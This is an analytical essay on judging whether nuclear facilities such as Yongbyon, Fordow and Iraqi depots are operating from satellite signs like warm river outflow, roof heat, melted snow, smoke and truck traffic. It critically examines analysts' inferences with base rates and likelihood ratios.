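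Ordinary photographs can help if the site is in a dry climate. Reactors that use river water often have holding ponds for a reserve supply, and a dried-out pond suggests that the operators no longer need it. A Corona photograph from 1969 shows three huge ponds near the Jiuquan reactor in China, two apparently full and one apparently dry. This sign would be useless at Savannah River because rain keeps the ponds full.

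### The river at Yongbyon

North Korea connected the 5 MWe reactor to the Kuryong River in 2013. Since then, the main outdoor sign that the reactor is operating has been found where its water enters the river. The ELWR next to it has its own outlet.

The water is sometimes visible in a sharp photograph. In Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor*, South Korean imagery analyst Bruce Songhak Chung describes a photograph from 3 November 2025 that shows foam where the 5 MWe reactor's water enters the river. Foam shows that a pump is running, but operators also run pumps to test a cooling system, so it matters whether the water is warm.

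The IAEA's account of the ELWR's start shows how much the water's temperature matters. From mid-October 2023, the agency saw a strong flow of water from the cooling system, and in November it said only that this was consistent with preparing the reactor for service. After later observations indicated that the water was warm, the IAEA (2023) described the discharge as a sign that the reactor had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. It added that it could not confirm the reactor's status without access.

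Thermal images can show the water's temperature. In Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon* (2021), three images from September to November 2021 show water near the 5 MWe reactor's outlet up to 4 °C warmer than the rest of the river. The clearest is an ASTER image taken at about 10:30 at night, when the land had cooled. Any river may look warm beside cold ground at night, so it is more useful to compare water at the outlet with water upstream.

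The analysts called these images conclusive evidence that the reactor was operating, and that seems justified. Used fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, but within about a day the output falls to less than 1 percent of the reactor's full power. That heat could hardly have warmed part of a river by several degrees on three dates over two months.

In winter, the warm water can be seen without a thermal sensor because it leaves an opening in the ice. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* describes a semicircle of open water around the outlet in the otherwise frozen river on 27 January 2022. The water was up to 3 °C warmer where it entered. On 4 February the day was 3.5 °C colder, but the opening had not changed, which suggests a fairly steady supply of heat. Fast-moving water can also keep a small hole open in ice, so an opening alone is weaker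 evidence than one with a measured temperature.

An analyst can't calculate the reactor's power from these observations without knowing both the volume of water flowing out each second and how much the reactor warmed it. A photograph shows the surface of the flow but not its depth, and a Landsat pixel averages the outlet with a large area of colder river and sometimes the bank.

The 5 MWe reactor shut down in August 2024, probably to change its fuel, and restarted that October. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025), warm water kept flowing while workers refurbished the building's roof and walls between April and July 2025. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) reports outflow visible in sharp images from January to April 2026.

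The ELWR's outflow has repeatedly stopped and started. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) reports no outflow in the available images between 8 August and 13 November 2025. The outflow then resumed, stopped again for several days, and became steady from 24 November. A single image from that month could have suggested either that the reactor was running or that it was shut down.

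Analysts disagree about what these interruptions mean. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (November 2025) takes them as a sign that North Korea was still testing the reactor before loading its fuel. The IAEA assessed that the reactor had operated for about 70 percent of the year to August 2025. Engineers can heat a new reactor's water without nuclear fuel, by running the pumps or bringing in steam, but they normally do this for weeks at a time. By early 2025 the warm outflow had continued with few interruptions for more than a year, so the IAEA's interpretation seems more likely.

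Burkhard and Bridges give the ELWR's nominal power as 100 MWt and calculate that it could make up to about 20 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. They estimate that it may have produced several kilograms by August 2025, but its actual power is unknown. They use the outflow to help count the days of operation, but a day at low power looks much like a day at full power, which makes the plutonium estimate less certain.

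A long shutdown can also have more than one explanation. The August shutdown might have allowed North Korea to replace the fuel, but it also came soon after floods in July and August breached the dam that keeps the river deep enough for both reactors. However, 38 North saw no sign that flooding had interrupted their operation.

The table lists dates when analysts reported on both outlets. The two 2026 entries before the IAEA's statement draw on Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* and *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase*. The IAEA's latest assessment comes from AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

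| Date | 5 MWe reactor | ELWR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Outflow | No outflow | 38 North |
| 3 November 2025 | Foam; water near the shore at 8 °C | No outflow | Daily NK |
| 13 November 2025 | Outflow | Outflow | 38 North |
| 5 December 2025 | Hot outflow; steam from turbine building | Outflow; melted snow around outlet | Burkhard and Bridges |
| Late January 2026 | Thawed riverbank | Thawed riverbank | Daily NK |
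| 28 March 2026 | Outflow | Outflow | Daily NK |
| 18 November 2026 | Probably operating, in its seventh fuel cycle | Operating since April 2026 | AsiaOne |

The last two ELWR entries show water flowing on 28 March, but the IAEA dating the current period of operation from April. The reactor may have stopped briefly between those dates, or the pumps may have been running in March while the reactor was off. Only a temperature measurement from March could help decide which happened.

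### Heated roofs

Reactor buildings release most of their heat through the cooling water, but in a gaseous diffusion plant much of the hot equipment is just under the roof. Operators have to keep the uranium hexafluoride warm enough to stay a gas, and in the machines it is typically above 70 °C. American plants had their compressors on the upper floor, and fans drew in outside air below to cool the working areas and blew it out through roof vents.

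The roofs at Portsmouth were easy to detect. The plant typically drew about 2.6 kilowatts for each square meter of its main buildings. Landsat 5 could detect an increase in a roof's radiation of as little as 3 to 6 watts per square meter, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of that power. Each building covered at least 11 hectares, or seven Landsat 5 pixels. The roofs stood out clearly in 1994 and were faintly visible even on the windy day in 1991.

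The Lanzhou diffusion plant should have been almost as warm. Zhang and von Hippel estimate its power at full capacity at about 2.4 kilowatts per square meter. Yet a Landsat 5 thermal image from 3 February 1989 showed no sign of the main building. The plant may have been off, since China had stopped making highly enriched uranium there in 1987. Or it may have been running, but the building is so narrow that there was too little heat in each pixel to detect. Both explanations fit the image, so the image is hardly evidence of a shutdown.

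The first centrifuge plant at Almelo in the Netherlands measured about 120 by 120 meters, the size of one Landsat 5 pixel. Zhang and von Hippel estimate that it gave off 150 to 460 watts per square meter, compared with 70 for an ordinary American office building. Jasani and colleagues examined a Landsat 5 image of Almelo and its sister plant at Gronau, Germany, from 19 July 1992 and found no convincing signal from either. They thought it more likely that the roofs were too cool to detect than that both plants were off.

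A rough calculation shows why the results differed so much. It uses an illustrative figure of 2 percent for the share of each plant's heat that leaves through the roof surface, though the true share would vary with the roof and the ventilation. It also uses a heat loss of 11 watts per square meter of roof for each degree of extra warmth in calm air, and 30 in a brisk wind. The temperatures below are the average increase in a Landsat 5 pixel, based on Zhang and von Hippel's estimate of the floor area of Pakistan's Kahuta plant.

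| Plant | Heat per square meter of building | Increase in calm air | Increase in wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 2,600 W | 4.7 °C | 1.7 °C |
| Lanzhou | 2,400 W | 1.1 to 2.2 °C | 0.4 to 0.8 °C |
| Almelo | 150 to 460 W | 0.3 to 0.8 °C | 0.1 to 0.3 °C |
| Kahuta | 150 to 460 W | 0.01 to 0.06 °C | Less than 0.03 °C |

Portsmouth's thermal signal exceeds Landsat 5's detection threshold of 0.5 to 1 °C even in wind. Detecting Lanzhou depends on the weather and on where the pixels fall. Almelo is marginal at best, and Kahuta is far too small to detect.

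Sharper sensors would help at Kahuta, but the plant's roof still might not be very warm. To be 5 °C warmer than its surroundings in calm air, the roof would have to release about 55 watts per square meter. That is between an eighth and about a third of all the heat the plant makes, much of which cooling equipment would normally remove. Zhang and von Hippel add that one warm pixel would be far less convincing than the images of Portsmouth, which showed whole buildings.

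A roof can also stop looking warm while the plant keeps running. In a Landsat image from 25 April 2025, before the refurbishment at Yongbyon, Chung measured the 5 MWe reactor building at 22 to 23 °C, when the area averaged 19 °C. On 3 November, after the work, the building was at 3 to 4 °C, colder than its surroundings, while the water near the shore was at 8 °C. On 22 January 2026, the building was at −14 to −15 °C, about the same as the forest across the river.

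Chung thinks new insulation is the most likely cause, and he may be right. The building was also colder than the river, which he finds abnormal, but a river under ice stays near 0 °C, so in weather well below freezing almost any roof that loses little heat will be colder than the water. It is more useful to compare the building with itself in April, though the new roof complicates this. It is brighter, so it absorbs less sunlight before Landsat's mid-morning pass, and it may also have a lower emissivity. Any of these changes could make the building look colder.

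The river showed that the reactor was running throughout. In its longer series of images, Beyond Parallel had already found heat sometimes over the reactor buildings and sometimes in the water.

### Melted snow

Snow can reveal heat that is too weak for a thermal satellite to detect. Fresh snow is a good insulator, so it traps heat from the roof beneath it. When the air is at −10 °C, roughly 15 watts per square meter will keep the underside of a 5-centimeter layer at the melting point, and another 20 watts will melt the layer in about a day. On a bare roof in calm air, the same 35 watts would raise the surface temperature by about 3 °C, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of differences in sunlight or roofing.

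An ordinary photograph then shows the result at a resolution of half a meter or better, so an analyst can compare separate parts of a building. The opportunity is short because every roof is white immediately after a snowfall, and most may be bare after a few sunny days.

38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* reports that on 31 January 2025 the roofs of both reactors and their turbine buildings were clear of snow. Steam was rising from the 5 MWe reactor's turbine building, and water was flowing from both outlets. The melted snow at the reactors was consistent with other evidence that was already strong.

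At the centrifuge building, snow had melted on the roof of Hall 1 but not on the roof of Hall 2. 38 North's analysts concluded that Hall 2 was either not operating or better insulated.

They could not choose between these because melting depends on how much heat escapes through the roof, not on what the machines are producing. The heat escaping through each square meter is roughly the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature multiplied by the roof's U-value, which measures how easily the roof lets heat through. The U-value might be about 2 watts per square meter per degree for a poorly insulated roof and 0.3 for a well-insulated one. With the air outside at −10 °C, four imaginary halls would compare as follows.

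| Hall | Indoor temperature | U-value of roof | Heat through each square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, poor insulation | 20 °C | 2 | 60 W |
| Running, good insulation | 20 °C | 0.3 | 9 W |
| Idle and unheated, poor insulation | −5.5 °C | 2 | 9 W |
| Idle but heated for workers, poor insulation | 15 °C | 2 | 50 W |

The well-insulated running hall and the unheated idle one lose the same amount of heat, and snow would stay on both. The idle hall with workers inside would lose nearly as much heat as the poorly insulated running hall, and snow would melt on both.

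Centrifuge halls are especially difficult to assess from roof heat because their operators try to keep the indoor temperature constant. If cooling equipment holds a hall at 20 °C, the roof loses the same heat whether the hall contains 1,000 working centrifuges or 2,000. The cooling equipment removes the extra heat, so it would be a better guide to output. But North Korea removed the last of this plant's visible outdoor cooling units in 2021, and Burkhard and Bridges write that it is unclear how North Korea has controlled the temperature since.

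Comparing two halls in one image rules out some other explanations, because both had the same snowfall and nearly the same wind and sun. But their roofs may differ, since North Korea doubled the plant's floor space in 2013 and later renovated it. A photograph from another snowfall might settle the matter if it showed snow melting on Hall 2 with the same roof in place, because the insulation would not have changed. If snow stayed on Hall 2 for several more winters, the cause could still be either better insulation or less heat inside.

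In early 2022, Beyond Parallel found that snow had melted on the roofs of the centrifuge plant and the reprocessing plant, but its analysts did not think either was operating. The roofs were dark and sheltered from the cold northwest wind, so they absorbed and kept a lot of the sun's heat, and people working inside would have added some. If the plants had been running, the analysts would have expected the snow to melt faster and more evenly, and the thermal signals to be stronger, like those they had seen in March 2021.

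This argument is more convincing for the reprocessing plant than for the centrifuge plant. Reprocessing uses a lot of steam, so a cold building is evidence that the plant is not running. A centrifuge plant may never produce a strong thermal signal, as Almelo showed, so the lack of one is a poor reason to think the machines are off.

Stored material can also warm a building where nothing is being made. In January 2025, snow had partly melted on the building that stores used fuel from the 5 MWe reactor, and 38 North attributed this to fuel unloaded during the previous year's shutdown. After a few months, used fuel gives off heat at only about a thousandth of the rate it did in the reactor, or about 20 kilowatts for a reactor of some 20 MWt. That could have contributed to the melting, but ordinary heating in the building may have mattered as much.

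Watching how snow melts might help explain the cold thermal readings from the refurbished reactor building, because snow hides the new roofing and largely removes the effect of its color and emissivity. If snow stays on that roof but melts on a poorly insulated building nearby that is kept equally warm, insulation probably explains the readings. If it melts quickly on both, the readings probably came from the new surface.

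According to AsiaOne, North Korea began extending the centrifuge plant in mid-September 2026 and had finished the outside by late October. The IAEA also reports that enrichment at Yongbyon is continuing, but does not say which halls are in use. The extension gives analysts another roof to compare. If snow melts on it this winter, someone is probably heating the extension or running equipment inside. If the snow stays, the extension may be empty or may just have a better-insulated roof.

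## Vehicles, smoke and deliveries as signs of activity

A warm or snow-free roof may show that people are using a building, but it seldom shows what they are using it for. Analysts therefore also watch for smoke from the boilers and for trucks, coal and containers of chemicals going in and out.

To notice unusual traffic, an analyst needs a baseline, a record of how often vehicles appear at the site in ordinary times. The record has to include images that show no activity. Suppose trucks stood at a loading door in 3 of last year's 60 images, or 5 percent. Trucks in two of the next ten images would be weak evidence of a change, because at the old rate chance alone would produce that many or more about one time in 12. Trucks in four of the ten would be much stronger evidence, since chance would produce that many or more only about once in a thousand times. The calculation treats each image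 as independent, so it can mislead if one broken-down truck sits there for a week. Many satellites also pass at about the same hour each morning, so the baseline may miss the night shift entirely.

A departure from the baseline shows only that something has changed. To work out what, the analyst must link it to a step in a known process. A truck outside a canteen could be carrying anything, but a truck at the building where a reprocessing plant receives used fuel may well be delivering fuel.

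### Smoke and coal at Yongbyon

The reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which North Korea calls the Radiochemical Laboratory, gets its steam from a coal-fired plant about 500 meters away. Burkhard and Bridges explain that operators use steam early in the process to drive off radioactive gases, and later to shrink and solidify the liquid waste. Smoke from the steam plant is therefore the usual sign of reprocessing. But operators also need steam when they are only treating old waste, so analysts look at how long the smoke lasts.

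The length of time the steam plant ran helped distinguish reprocessing from waste treatment in 2021. In March, 38 North's analysts found that the plant had been running since at least 25 February but could not tell which of the two it was for, Seong Giho reported in the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy. The plant kept running until early July. According to Janes, the IAEA used design information that North Korea had supplied in 1992 to conclude that five months matched the time needed to reprocess all the fuel from the 5 MWe reactor. The run was also much longer than earlier periods of possible waste treatment or maintenance. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Indicates Activity at Yongbyon Nuclear Reprocessing Facilities* (2021) describes thermal images from that spring that also showed heat over the main processing halls.

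| When observers saw smoke or steam | How they interpreted it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February to early July 2021 | Reprocessing of a full reactor core | Janes |
| April to October 2022 | Waste treatment | Beyond Parallel |
| June to July 2023 | Waste treatment | Beyond Parallel |
| Occasionally in December 2024 | No reprocessing campaign | 38 North |
| Late January 2025 until some time after June | At first no campaign, later a probable one | 38 North |
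| 18 and 20 April 2026 | At least limited operations | Radio Free Asia |

The 2022 entry fits poorly with a rule based on duration, because it spans more than five months and still did not count as reprocessing. The smoke may not have been continuous. Another likely reason is that there was little fuel to reprocess, since the plant had just reprocessed a full core and the reactor had only restarted in July 2021.

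In early 2025 the same rule led analysts to wait too long. 38 North had images from 30 and 31 January that showed smoke, a patch of bare roof on the steam plant, and coal dust on the ground between the steam plant and the coal-crushing building. Two cargo trucks stood on the road to the fuel-receipt building. By 9 February the smoke and the trucks had gone. On 22 February there was smoke again, steam at the reprocessing plant, and another pair of trucks.

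38 North's analysts judged that this intermittent smoke did not show that a new campaign had begun, because in past campaigns the smoke had continued for several weeks at a time. They suggested that the cause was either waste treatment or preparation for a campaign. Workers have to move chemicals into the process area before a campaign can start.

The IAEA later concluded that a reprocessing campaign had started in late January, and that signs of reprocessing continued until September. Burkhard and Bridges report that the campaign relied on steam generation and occasional chemical deliveries, and estimate that it yielded four to six kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. By November 2025, 38 North's analysts also thought a campaign had probably taken place. They had seen smoke throughout the spring and had regularly seen vehicles at the fuel-receipt building. Grossi said in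 March 2026 that the plant had operated from January to September, according to Financial News (2026).

38 North's caution was reasonable in February, when a few images over about three weeks could not show whether smoke was continuous. A single image without smoke is weak evidence that the boilers had stopped for long. The old pattern may also have been a poor guide, because North Korea had renovated the steam plant in 2024 and new boilers may smoke less. And this time there was fuel to reprocess, since North Korea had probably unloaded a core from the reactor the previous autumn.

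The fuel supply suggests that the steam in April 2026 did not come from reprocessing. The 5 MWe reactor has been in the same fuel cycle since October 2024, so it had no newly unloaded core to send to the plant. Burkhard and Bridges saw trucks at the fuel-receipt building in November and December 2025, after the reprocessing campaign had ended, so vehicles sometimes go there when the plant is not reprocessing.

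### Lights at night

Some weather satellites have cameras that can record artificial light at night. Daily NK published an image from one of them, Suomi NPP, taken over Yongbyon at 1:30 a.m. on 28 January 2026. The complex was dark except for lights on the road from the reactors toward the reprocessing plant. Chung, the South Korean imagery analyst, interpreted the lights as vehicle headlights and a possible sign of covert work at night.

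Lights in a single night image are weak evidence of vehicles on a road. The satellite camera's pixels are about 750 meters wide, so it cannot show whether a light is on the road or beside it, or whether it moves. A lamp at a checkpoint or a crew repairing a pipe could look the same as headlights. Because the satellite passes every night, an analyst could count how often that pixel lights up over a winter. Lights in a pixel that is dark on 95 nights out of 100 are at least unusual, but if guards drive along the road most nights, their headlights are part of the baseline.

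### Tanker trucks in Iraq

Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991, and investigators found no credible sign that it had made more since. But in October 2002, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed, traces the judgment about new production mainly to satellite images of trucks.

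From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material in and out of Iraqi ammunition depots. At about 11 sites they noticed features they associated with chemical weapons. The most important was the "Samarra-type" truck, a distinctive tanker that had regularly accompanied chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War. They also saw unusual security arrangements, and at one or more sites someone had graded the topsoil, which looked like an attempt to remove traces.

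The analysts then inferred from the tankers that the shipments were chemical, from the number of shipments that Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces, and from that distribution that Iraq must have restarted production within the year. The October estimate stated this conclusion without qualification. If each step had an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the conclusion would have had only about a 51 percent chance.

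After the war, American investigators inspected in depth the two sites that had shown the strongest signs of chemical munitions and found none at either. Imagery analysts then re-examined their pictures of one of them, the Al Musayyib Barracks, with the help of interviews with its former commanders, and this time saw ordinary maintenance and supply work. The commission adds that the tankers could have been carrying water or standing by in case of fire, a sensible precaution at an ammunition depot.

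The apparent increase in activity arose because American satellites had begun taking more pictures. Until 2000 they had photographed Iraq mostly to support patrols of the no-fly zones. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and it expanded greatly in March 2002, when analysts began to see the new shipments.

If a tanker visits a depot on a steady 5 percent of days, four images in a season have a 19 percent chance of catching it at least once, and 20 images have a 64 percent chance. When the number of images rises, an analyst who counts sightings without dividing by the number of images will think the depot has become busier.

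This problem was worst at Al Musayyib, which no one had photographed regularly before March 2002 because no one had linked it to chemical or biological weapons. Analysts therefore had no baseline for it. The commission thinks they could have learned something from sites with a long run of earlier images, where an apparent increase in activity might have been real. But the people who directed the satellites had not clearly told the analysts that coverage had changed.

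Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used evidence of this kind in his case against Iraq at the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. He showed an image of bunkers at Taji and called a truck beside them a decontamination vehicle and "a signature item." He also showed images of Al Musayyib, with cargo trucks and what he said was another decontamination vehicle in May 2002, and freshly graded ground in July. Nine days later, Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspectors, replied that Powell's two images of a munitions depot were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions there could just as easily have been routine.

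The commission found that the agencies had only a few informants, most of them poor sources. The agencies rated none of the informants' reports of renewed production "highly reliable." Analysts were also more confident about the chemical program because they believed in a hidden biological one, a belief that rested largely on one man's fabrications.

### Weighing a sign

A likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change an analyst's mind. It is the probability of seeing the sign if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. The analyst multiplies the odds before the observation by this ratio to get the odds after it.

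Suppose an analyst in 2002 thought there was a 30 percent chance that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. Suppose also that if Iraq was moving them, a tanker would appear at a depot 80 percent of the time. How much a sighting should change the analyst's estimate depends on how often tankers appear at depots that hold only ordinary ammunition.

| Chance of a tanker at an ordinary depot | Likelihood ratio | Probability of chemical weapons after a sighting |
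|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.3 | 36 percent |
| 5 percent | 16 | 87 percent |

The analysts knew that tankers had accompanied chemical weapons in the past, which is relevant to the 80 percent figure. They paid too little attention to the figures in the first column, which determine whether the sighting is strong evidence.

Repeated sightings can make a weak sign look strong. If each of 11 depots contributed an independent likelihood ratio of 1.3, the combined ratio would be about 24, and the probability would rise from 30 to 91 percent. But if the Iraqi army kept a water tanker at most of its depots, all 11 sightings have the same explanation and together provide little more evidence than one.

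### The trucks at Fordow

In June 2025, a row of trucks at Fordow, the Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, raised the same problem. Maxar, an American satellite company, photographed 16 cargo trucks on the road to the tunnels on 19 June, six days after Israel began its attacks. By the next day, most had moved about a kilometer away, while other trucks and several bulldozers were near the entrance. American bombers struck the plant on the night of 21 June.

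TWZ's *Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (2025) argued that Iran was blocking the tunnels at Fordow with earth, probably against a raid by Israeli commandos. Most of the vehicles seen there looked like dump trucks, which workers would use with bulldozers to move earth but which would be a strange choice for moving uranium. Images taken after the strike showed the entrances packed with dirt. Many people had assumed that Iran was moving its enriched uranium to safety, and OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2025) quotes one expert who said that the trucks were "apparently hauling stuff away."

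The vehicle types are strong evidence that Iran blocked the tunnels, but much weaker evidence that it did not also move uranium. Jeffrey Lewis was certain at the time that the trucks had covered the entrances, but thought they might also have taken away sensitive equipment, since Iran could plainly still drive trucks in daylight.

A better candidate for a uranium shipment had appeared at Isfahan ten days earlier. The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear chief* (2026) describes an Airbus image from 9 June of a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel there. Observers believe the containers held highly enriched uranium. Balluffier (2026), in *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025*, reports that experts found the cargo's arrangement consistent with hazardous material, though some said Iran might have staged it as a signal or a deception. If the containers did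 hold uranium, one truck can carry a large amount, and moving uranium at Fordow would not have required 16.

Later evidence also favors blocking. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, found Fordow's entrances still full of soil on 2 November 2025 and thought that probably no one had gone in. They report that the IAEA still believed in November that the uranium had not left the three sites where Iran kept it before the war. In March 2026, Al-Monitor quoted Grossi as saying that neither the agency nor others watching the Isfahan site had seen movement suggesting a transfer.

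Nobody has checked this on the ground. According to Arab News' *Iran’s highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site*, Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, and the IAEA believes that about 200 kilograms of it is in the Isfahan tunnels. Grossi called the Isfahan location a best estimate because inspectors have not been able to see whether their seals are still in place. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* reported in June 2026 that the agency had detected no further movement at Isfahan or Natanz since the new war began in February.

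How reassuring that is depends on how closely anyone was watching. A satellite that passes once a day has about a 4 percent chance of observing a truck that stops at a tunnel for one hour at a random time. Governments may have watched far more often, but they have not published what they saw. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported on 13 November that the IAEA still did not know the exact location of Isfahan's enrichment plant or whether it contained nuclear material.

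## How well thermal images matched known operations at Yongbyon

Outsiders rarely learn what was happening inside a site when a satellite passed over, but a UN panel, the IAEA and several research groups have kept dated accounts of when Yongbyon's plants ran. Beyond Parallel (2024) checked its 29 normalized Landsat images from January 2022 to March 2024 against such accounts.

The analysts compared the heat in each image with ordinary satellite images, interviews, and reports from the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored sanctions on North Korea. They found no case of strong heat over a reactor that was off. Beyond Parallel therefore considers it reasonable to conclude from a strong reading alone that a reactor is probably running. A weak reading does not mean that a reactor is probably off, because the reactors often looked cool while they were running.

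### What the images showed at the reactors

| Heat over the reactors | Reported status | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Running | April, June, July, September and December 2022; July, October and December 2023 |
| Weak | Running | January, May, August and October 2022; March and November 2023; January 2024 |
| None distinguishable | Running | February 2023 |
| Weak or none | Interrupted | November 2022; April and September 2023 |

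"Running" means that at least one of the two reactors was operating. Until October 2023 that was the 5 MWe reactor.

The match was closest on 22 July 2022, when the thermal image showed heat over the 5 MWe reactor and an ordinary image from the same day showed cooling water leaving it. On 13 December 2022 and 24 December 2023, the heat extended into the river downstream, but Landsat could not show which reactor had warmed the water.

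On 1 July 2023 the reactor was clearly warmer than average, but the hottest building nearby was a foundry. The analysts could attribute heat to the reactor only because they already knew which building it was.

The clearest miss was on 7 February 2023, when the thermal image showed nothing unusual at the 5 MWe reactor, although an ordinary image taken three days earlier showed water flowing from its outlet. Beyond Parallel thinks Landsat's limited sensitivity is the most likely reason for such misses. A reactor that has just started also takes hours or days to warm its surroundings.

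### How often the images detected a running reactor

The images showed strong heat in 8 of the 16 months when the facility was listed as running, a detection rate of 50 percent. With so few months, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25 to 75 percent.

The lists may also overstate how well the method works. The study covers 27 months but assigns only 19 to the four outcomes, and none of the other eight is among the strong months. For one of the eight, March 2024, Beyond Parallel reports no significant heat at either reactor on the 13th. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes continuing signs that the 5 MWe reactor was operating in that period, apart from short stops, so this was probably another miss. If a reactor was running in all eight months, the detection rate falls to 8 in 24, or one in three.

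However, some of the misses may have been correct readings. The IAEA counted eleven shutdowns of a few days each at the 5 MWe reactor between August 2023 and August 2024, and one of up to 26 days. If the short ones averaged three days, the reactor was off for about a tenth of the time it would be listed as running in a monthly record. At that rate, one or two of the 16 images would show a stopped reactor.

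An analyst who ignored the thermal images and wrote "running" every month would have been right in 16 of the 19 months, compared with 11 for an analyst who wrote "running" only after a strong reading.

### The evidence for "no false positives"

The analysts needed images of stopped reactors to measure false positives, and they appear to have had only three. The best one is from 27 September 2023, during the long shutdown that the IAEA also reported. In it, the reactor was warmer than the wooded valleys to the east but no warmer than the surrounding fields.

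The match is less certain for the image from 11 November 2022. Water was flowing from the reactor on 2 November, and the UN panel placed the interruption in mid-November, so the reactor may still have been running on the 11th. Beyond Parallel acknowledges that dates this vague are hard to match to a single image.

The study dates the April interruption to 2023 in one sentence and 2022 in the next, and compares it with an image from 17 April. The account of the cooling water comes from a 38 North report of April 2023. But Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over Yongbyon on a fixed eight-day cycle, and 17 April 2023 does not fit that cycle, whereas 17 April 2022 and the other image dates discussed in the study do. The analysts may therefore have compared a 2022 image with a 2023 shutdown. Even if the image is from 2023, the comparison is poor, because the water had started flowing again on 12 April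 and flowed until the 20th.

Even if all three images were sound, they would be weak evidence. With no false positives in three tries, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the false-positive rate is 63 percent. Bringing that limit below 10 percent would take 29 images of a stopped reactor, none showing strong heat. If the eight strong readings had been spread at random among the 19 months, there would still have been about a one in six chance that none fell during the three interruptions.

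The ELWR was off until October 2023, but this period does not provide many more tests because the ELWR stands only 120 to 150 meters from a reactor that was usually running. That distance is not much more than the width of one Landsat thermal pixel.

Beyond Parallel's *Yongbyon’s Status during the Trump-Kim Summits* adds five usable images from December 2018 to May 2019, when both reactors were shut down. None showed strong heat over the reactors. However, the study's three images from March to June 2018, when the 5 MWe reactor was running, showed no strong heat either. Because the readings were much the same whether the reactor was on or off, the five images from the shutdown are weak evidence that the method can distinguish the two.

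The three images cannot rule out a detection rate of 50 percent and a false-positive rate of 20 percent. At those rates, a strong reading has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, so an analyst who began at even odds should end at about 71 percent. That is useful support for other evidence, but much weaker than "no false positives" suggests. Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows production underway at Kaesong complex* has already extended the finding to an industrial complex elsewhere in North Korea, citing the study as a reason for confidence in thermal readings there.

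### Analysts who knew the answer

The analysts knew the reported status of each plant when they judged its heat, and they set no numerical cutoff for a strong reading.

On 1 June 2018, the reprocessing plant looked warmer than it had in March and April. It was not fully operating, and the analysts attributed the warmth to its dark roofs and sheltered valley. On 12 June 2022, when other sources reported that the plant was working, the analysts took strong heat there as support for those reports. Both judgments may be right, but the two images alone gave no good reason to explain the heat differently.

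The comparison data also came partly from satellites. Several of the reactor's operating dates came from ordinary images of cooling water, and the IAEA also relies heavily on imagery. Flowing water and a warm roof are separate signs, so the test wasn't circular. But the study measured how well one kind of outside observation agreed with others, and nobody could check either against the reactor's operating log. The UN panel can no longer add to the record because Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024.

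A better test would use thermal images of small reactors with published daily power records. The images would be undated, and the analysts would not know when the reactors had run.

### Summer heat at the reprocessing and centrifuge plants

Beyond Parallel found the two other plants harder to interpret. The third part of its study lists 16 months of strong heat at the reprocessing plant and 10 of weak or barely visible heat. At the centrifuge plant, the figures are 12 and 14. June 2023 is missing from both plants' lists.

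Strong heat in the thermal images was not a reliable sign that the reprocessing plant was operating. Observers reported smoke from its steam plant from April to October 2022, and the IAEA dates the next period of operation from late June to late August 2023. The images showed strong heat in all nine of those months for which the study gives a reading. But they also showed it in 7 of the other 17 months, including October and November 2023 and March 2024, when the IAEA had seen no operation of the steam plant since August. Some other work may have warmed the buildings, but the time of year explains the readings better.

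| Season | Strong heat at reprocessing plant | Strong heat at centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| December to February | 0 of 8 months | 0 of 8 months |
| March to November | 16 of 18 months | 12 of 18 months |

Predicting strong heat from March to November and weak heat in winter would have matched 24 of the 26 readings at the reprocessing plant, compared with only 19 for predictions based on the steam plant's reported operation. Normalization evidently did not remove the effect of the season at these dark-roofed buildings.

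The UN panel judged that the centrifuge plant ran continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024, so the plant cannot be used to test for false positives. Over that period, the images showed strong heat in 11 of 24 months. All the winter readings were weak, although the plant was presumably just as active then.

The reactor readings do not follow the seasons in this way. They were strong in both Decembers and weak in May and August 2022. This counts in the study's favor and suggests that analysts should not use one rule for all the buildings at a site.

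Seasonal warming probably also misled the analysts in their study of the Trump–Kim summits. After the Hanoi meeting failed in February 2019, they saw increasingly concentrated heat at the reprocessing plant through April and May and suggested that all operations at Yongbyon had restarted. The reactors showed no strong heat, however, and according to Janes, the IAEA saw no sign that the 5 MWe reactor was operating from early December 2018 until July 2021. Judging by the later images, the reprocessing plant would probably have warmed between February and May even if it was idle.

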